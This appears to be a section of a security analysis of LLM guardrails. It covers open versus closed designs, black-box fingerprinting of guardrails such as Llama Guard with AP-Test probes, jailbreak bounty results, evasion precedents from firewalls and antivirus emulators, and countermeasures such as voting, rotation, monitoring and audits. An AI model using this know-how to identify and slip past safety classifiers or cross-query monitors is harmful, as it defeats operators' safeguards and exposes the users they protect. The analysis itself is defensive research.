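Anyone can examine an open system for free. Closing it adds a cost, which can deter researchers but not malicious hackers, who tend to earn larger rewards. Suppose it takes $1,000 worth of work to examine the shop's secret guardrail, and each hacker has an even chance of being first. A researcher hoping for a $500 bounty expects to lose $750, while a fraudster who could steal $10,000 expects to gain $4,000, so only the fraudster has a financial reason to examine it.

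Park and Park prove that, if there are enough hackers, a bad one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. They argue that the number required is realistic. For example, if five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%. The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free.

The model also covers only the discovery of flaws and assumes that reported ones get fixed. That assumption is doubtful for guardrails. Davies and colleagues say their attack exploits fundamental properties of classifiers rather than a one-off vulnerability that a company can patch. Similarly, when a researcher reports one harmful text that Llama Guard 3 lets through, a great many others remain. Openness probably leads to fewer fixes in guardrails than in ordinary software, though it lets operators compare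 products before choosing one.

Park and Park's sense of openness also includes paying researchers and promising not to sue them, so an operator can invite scrutiny without publishing weights. Anthropic did this with a version of its classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on any harmful question. According to Davies and colleagues, participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Within seven days, participants had found one universal jailbreak, and four of them had extracted harmful answers to the eight test questions.

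### Earlier experience with firewalls and antivirus engines

A web application firewall checks requests to a website and blocks the ones that look like attacks, so from outside it behaves much like an input guardrail. In *Back in Black* (2016), Argyros, Stais and colleagues studied how to infer such a filter's rules from queries and responses alone. They found that existing learning algorithms needed a very large number of queries.

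The same group's *SFADiff* (2016) looks for differences between firewalls. It builds a model of each one from its responses, compares the models, and checks every apparent difference on the real firewalls. It found differences between products and even between versions of one product. Stais describes how they turned such differences into a decision tree for ModSecurity and two versions of PHPIDS. Each response determines the next input to send, and two inputs can be enough to tell the three firewalls apart.

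AP-Test is less efficient, since it sends all 50 probes regardless of the first responses. A tester with several candidates could probably send fewer by choosing each probe based on earlier responses. Two probes would probably be too few, because a refusal may come from the language model rather than the guardrail, and a single probe can fail even on the right guardrail.

The evasions that *SFADiff* found came instead from two firewalls that did not interpret a web page's code exactly as a browser does, which a firewall has to do. All three of the previously unknown mismatches let attacks through. WildGuard's inability to read requests in images is a similar problem. An operator can look for these gaps whether or not attackers know the product's name.

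Antivirus engines offer a more worrying precedent. Many run a suspicious program in an emulator, a simulated computer, and watch what it does. Malware can look for signs of the emulator, such as odd timing, and behave harmlessly if it finds them. *AVLeak* (Blackthorne, Bulazel and colleagues, 2016) found such signs by black-box testing, which avoids the expert work of reverse-engineering the emulator. In a talk on the project, Bulazel (2016) said that over 80% of malware showed evasive behavior in the second half of 2015. That figure covers evasion in general, but it suggests that attackers will make the effort to recognize a defense if they benefit from it.

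Malware can check its surroundings and adapt while the emulator is running it, but a fraudster's message can't. The fraudster therefore has to identify the guardrail beforehand by sending separate messages, which the operator can see.

Keeping a product closed may not stop outsiders from detecting it. *SandPrint* (2016) used characteristics of public malware sandboxes (systems for running suspicious programs safely) to detect commercial security appliances whose internals the researchers had not seen. The method showed only that a program was running in a sandbox, not which one. But a closed guardrail built from an open one could be recognized in a similar way, as Aegis is by the probes for Llama Guard.

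### Measures that act on the guardrail

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* proposes three countermeasures: monitoring for suspicious queries, withholding or obscuring responses to anomalous ones, and changing the guardrail's policy over time. Yao and colleagues did not test any of them. Evidence for other measures is also mostly indirect.

| Measure | Knowledge it limits | Main cost |
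|---|---|---|
| Further training on private data | decisions; identity only if the training is heavy | labeled data and new tests |
| Not releasing the guardrail or close relatives | identity and decisions | others cannot use or examine it |
| Changing it over time | decisions and identity, until the attacker tests again | testing each version; inconsistent verdicts |
| Combining several | identity and decisions, depending on the rule for blocking | computing, and more errors of one kind under some rules |
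| Monitoring across queries | mostly decisions; identity and coverage to some extent | stored conversations; suspended customers |

None of these does much to hide that a guardrail exists or which layer refused.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend training the guardrail on private data, or starting from a base model that isn't public, to make attacks prepared on a stand-in less likely to transfer. They tested neither. Light training probably does little to hide the original guardrail's identity, since both versions of Aegis still matched Llama Guard. It may still make attacks less likely to transfer if it corrects the errors that an attacker would exploit. An operator can check in advance whether the original is still identifiable by running AP-Test with probes for it, and whether the errors were corrected by counting the harmful texts that the new version catches and the original misses.

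They also advise companies not to publish a guardrail they depend on, or a closely related model, and not to offer it as a separate moderation service. Withholding the weights stops AP-Test. Closing the separate service would block the method Shen and colleagues used to copy OpenAI's moderation classifier. Neither step would stop an attack developed on a substitute model, and both come too late for an operator who already uses Llama Guard, because its weights are public. Smaller companies would also lose a free guardrail, and researchers would lose the chance to measure its errors.

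Changing the guardrail, for example by upgrading from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3, makes an attacker's earlier identification out of date, but the attacker can test again. AP-Test needs 400 messages for four candidates, which takes about a week at 60 messages a day. If the operator changes the guardrail monthly, the attacker still has about three weeks to use the result. More frequent changes mean more testing, and customers will find that requests that worked last week now fail.

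An operator could instead pick one of several guardrails at random for each message. Davies and colleagues did not try their attack on classifiers that vary this much. However, an attacker can keep resending the same message. A message that gets past one guardrail in four has a 76% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts.

Running several guardrails together may not hide any of them. Yang and colleagues found this with one guardrail at the input and another at the output. Two guardrails at the same point would be no harder to identify if the system blocks whatever either one flags, because the second can only add refusals, and more refusals never lower the match score.

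Requiring two guardrails to flag a message before the system blocks it should have the opposite effect. Most guard-specific probes would get through, and AP-Test would report every candidate as absent. The table shows how this rule affects accuracy if each guardrail misses 20% of harmful messages, flags 5% of harmless ones, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule | Probe for one of the guardrails | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
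|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | blocked | 20% | 5% |
| Two, either can block | blocked | 4% | 10% |
| Two, both must agree | passes | 36% | 0.3% |
| Three, two must agree | passes | 10% | 0.7% |

On these figures, a vote among three guardrails hides all of them from AP-Test and makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single guardrail, but it takes roughly three times the computing. Real guardrails would do less well because they are derived from some of the same models and share training data, so they miss some of the same texts. Yang and colleagues did not test a system that uses voting, so the effect on identification is also a prediction.

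Monitoring across many queries has somewhat better support. Davies and colleagues recommend it because their attack is hard to stop by checking one message at a time but triggers a very large number of flags. Monitoring would be less effective against attacks prepared on a copy or a stand-in, because these send the live system few messages.

Counting flags alone would also catch honest customers. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured on ordinary harmless requests, a customer who sends 200 such requests collects about 26 flags from WildGuard and 2 from Llama Guard 3. A limit of 20 flags would usually interrupt AP-Test, but with WildGuard it would suspend this customer too. A better monitor would also consider how odd the messages look and how they relate to one another, which means storing customers' conversations long enough to compare them.

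Withholding responses to anomalous queries, as Yao and colleagues suggest, would deprive a surrogate guardrail of training data and cause false matches in AP-Test.

### People with good reasons to ask

The same measures also hinder people who identify guardrails for legitimate purposes. A red team, which attacks a system on its owner's behalf, needs to know which layer failed. A bank that runs its own agent can give the team its logs, but if the bank bought the agent from a vendor who won't share the logs, identifying the guardrail from outside becomes useful.

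The bank may also want to check that the vendor runs the guardrail it promised. AP-Test suits this purpose well, because there is only one candidate and good reason to expect it. Suppose the test is right for 95% of systems with the guardrail and 95% of those without it, and that nine vendors in ten keep their promise. A match is then right more than 99% of the time. A result of "absent" is much less reliable, because the share of such results that are wrong is

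(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

The bank should therefore ask for an explanation before accusing the vendor. Even a correct match shows only that the guardrail is running, and the vendor may have set the threshold so high that it blocks very little.

AP-Test tends to match derivatives of a guardrail, which helps owners look for unlicensed use. But the operator may have a license, or may use an unrelated guardrail that the owner never tested. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) shows that identifying software from its responses tends to produce a wrong name, rather than no match, when the list of candidates is incomplete. A match is therefore a good reason for the owner to request an inspection, but poor evidence on its own in a dispute.

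### Telling an auditor and nobody else

Security researchers already use coordinated disclosure, which Hall and colleagues describe: the finder of a flaw tells the maker first and the public later, leaving time for a fix. Davies and colleagues told the two companies about their attack at least six weeks before publishing it, and both reproduced it.

A vendor could likewise show its guardrail to an auditor, who could give the bank more information than AP-Test can. The auditor could read the threshold and other settings, and could examine a proprietary guardrail as easily as an open one. An inspection only covers the day it takes place, but the auditor could record the guardrail's verdicts on a list of ordinary requests, then send the same requests to the live system later, unannounced, and compare the verdicts. A dishonest vendor would find these requests much harder to recognise than AP-Test's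 garbled probes.

Red teams could get the logs they need under the same kind of agreement. Owners looking for unlicensed copies would still need evidence from outside, because a company that runs one has no reason to invite an auditor.

Private disclosure also gives up most of the benefit that Park and Park expect from openness, since a few auditors will probably find fewer flaws than many independent researchers. An operator with an open guardrail could reasonably compromise by publishing the guardrail's name and the categories it covers, and showing the threshold, private instructions and blocklists only to auditors. If those details leak, the operator can change them without training a new model. However, publishing the name means attackers no longer have to send messages that get flagged in order to discover it. This matters most to an operator who monitors accounts closely and suspends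 them quickly.
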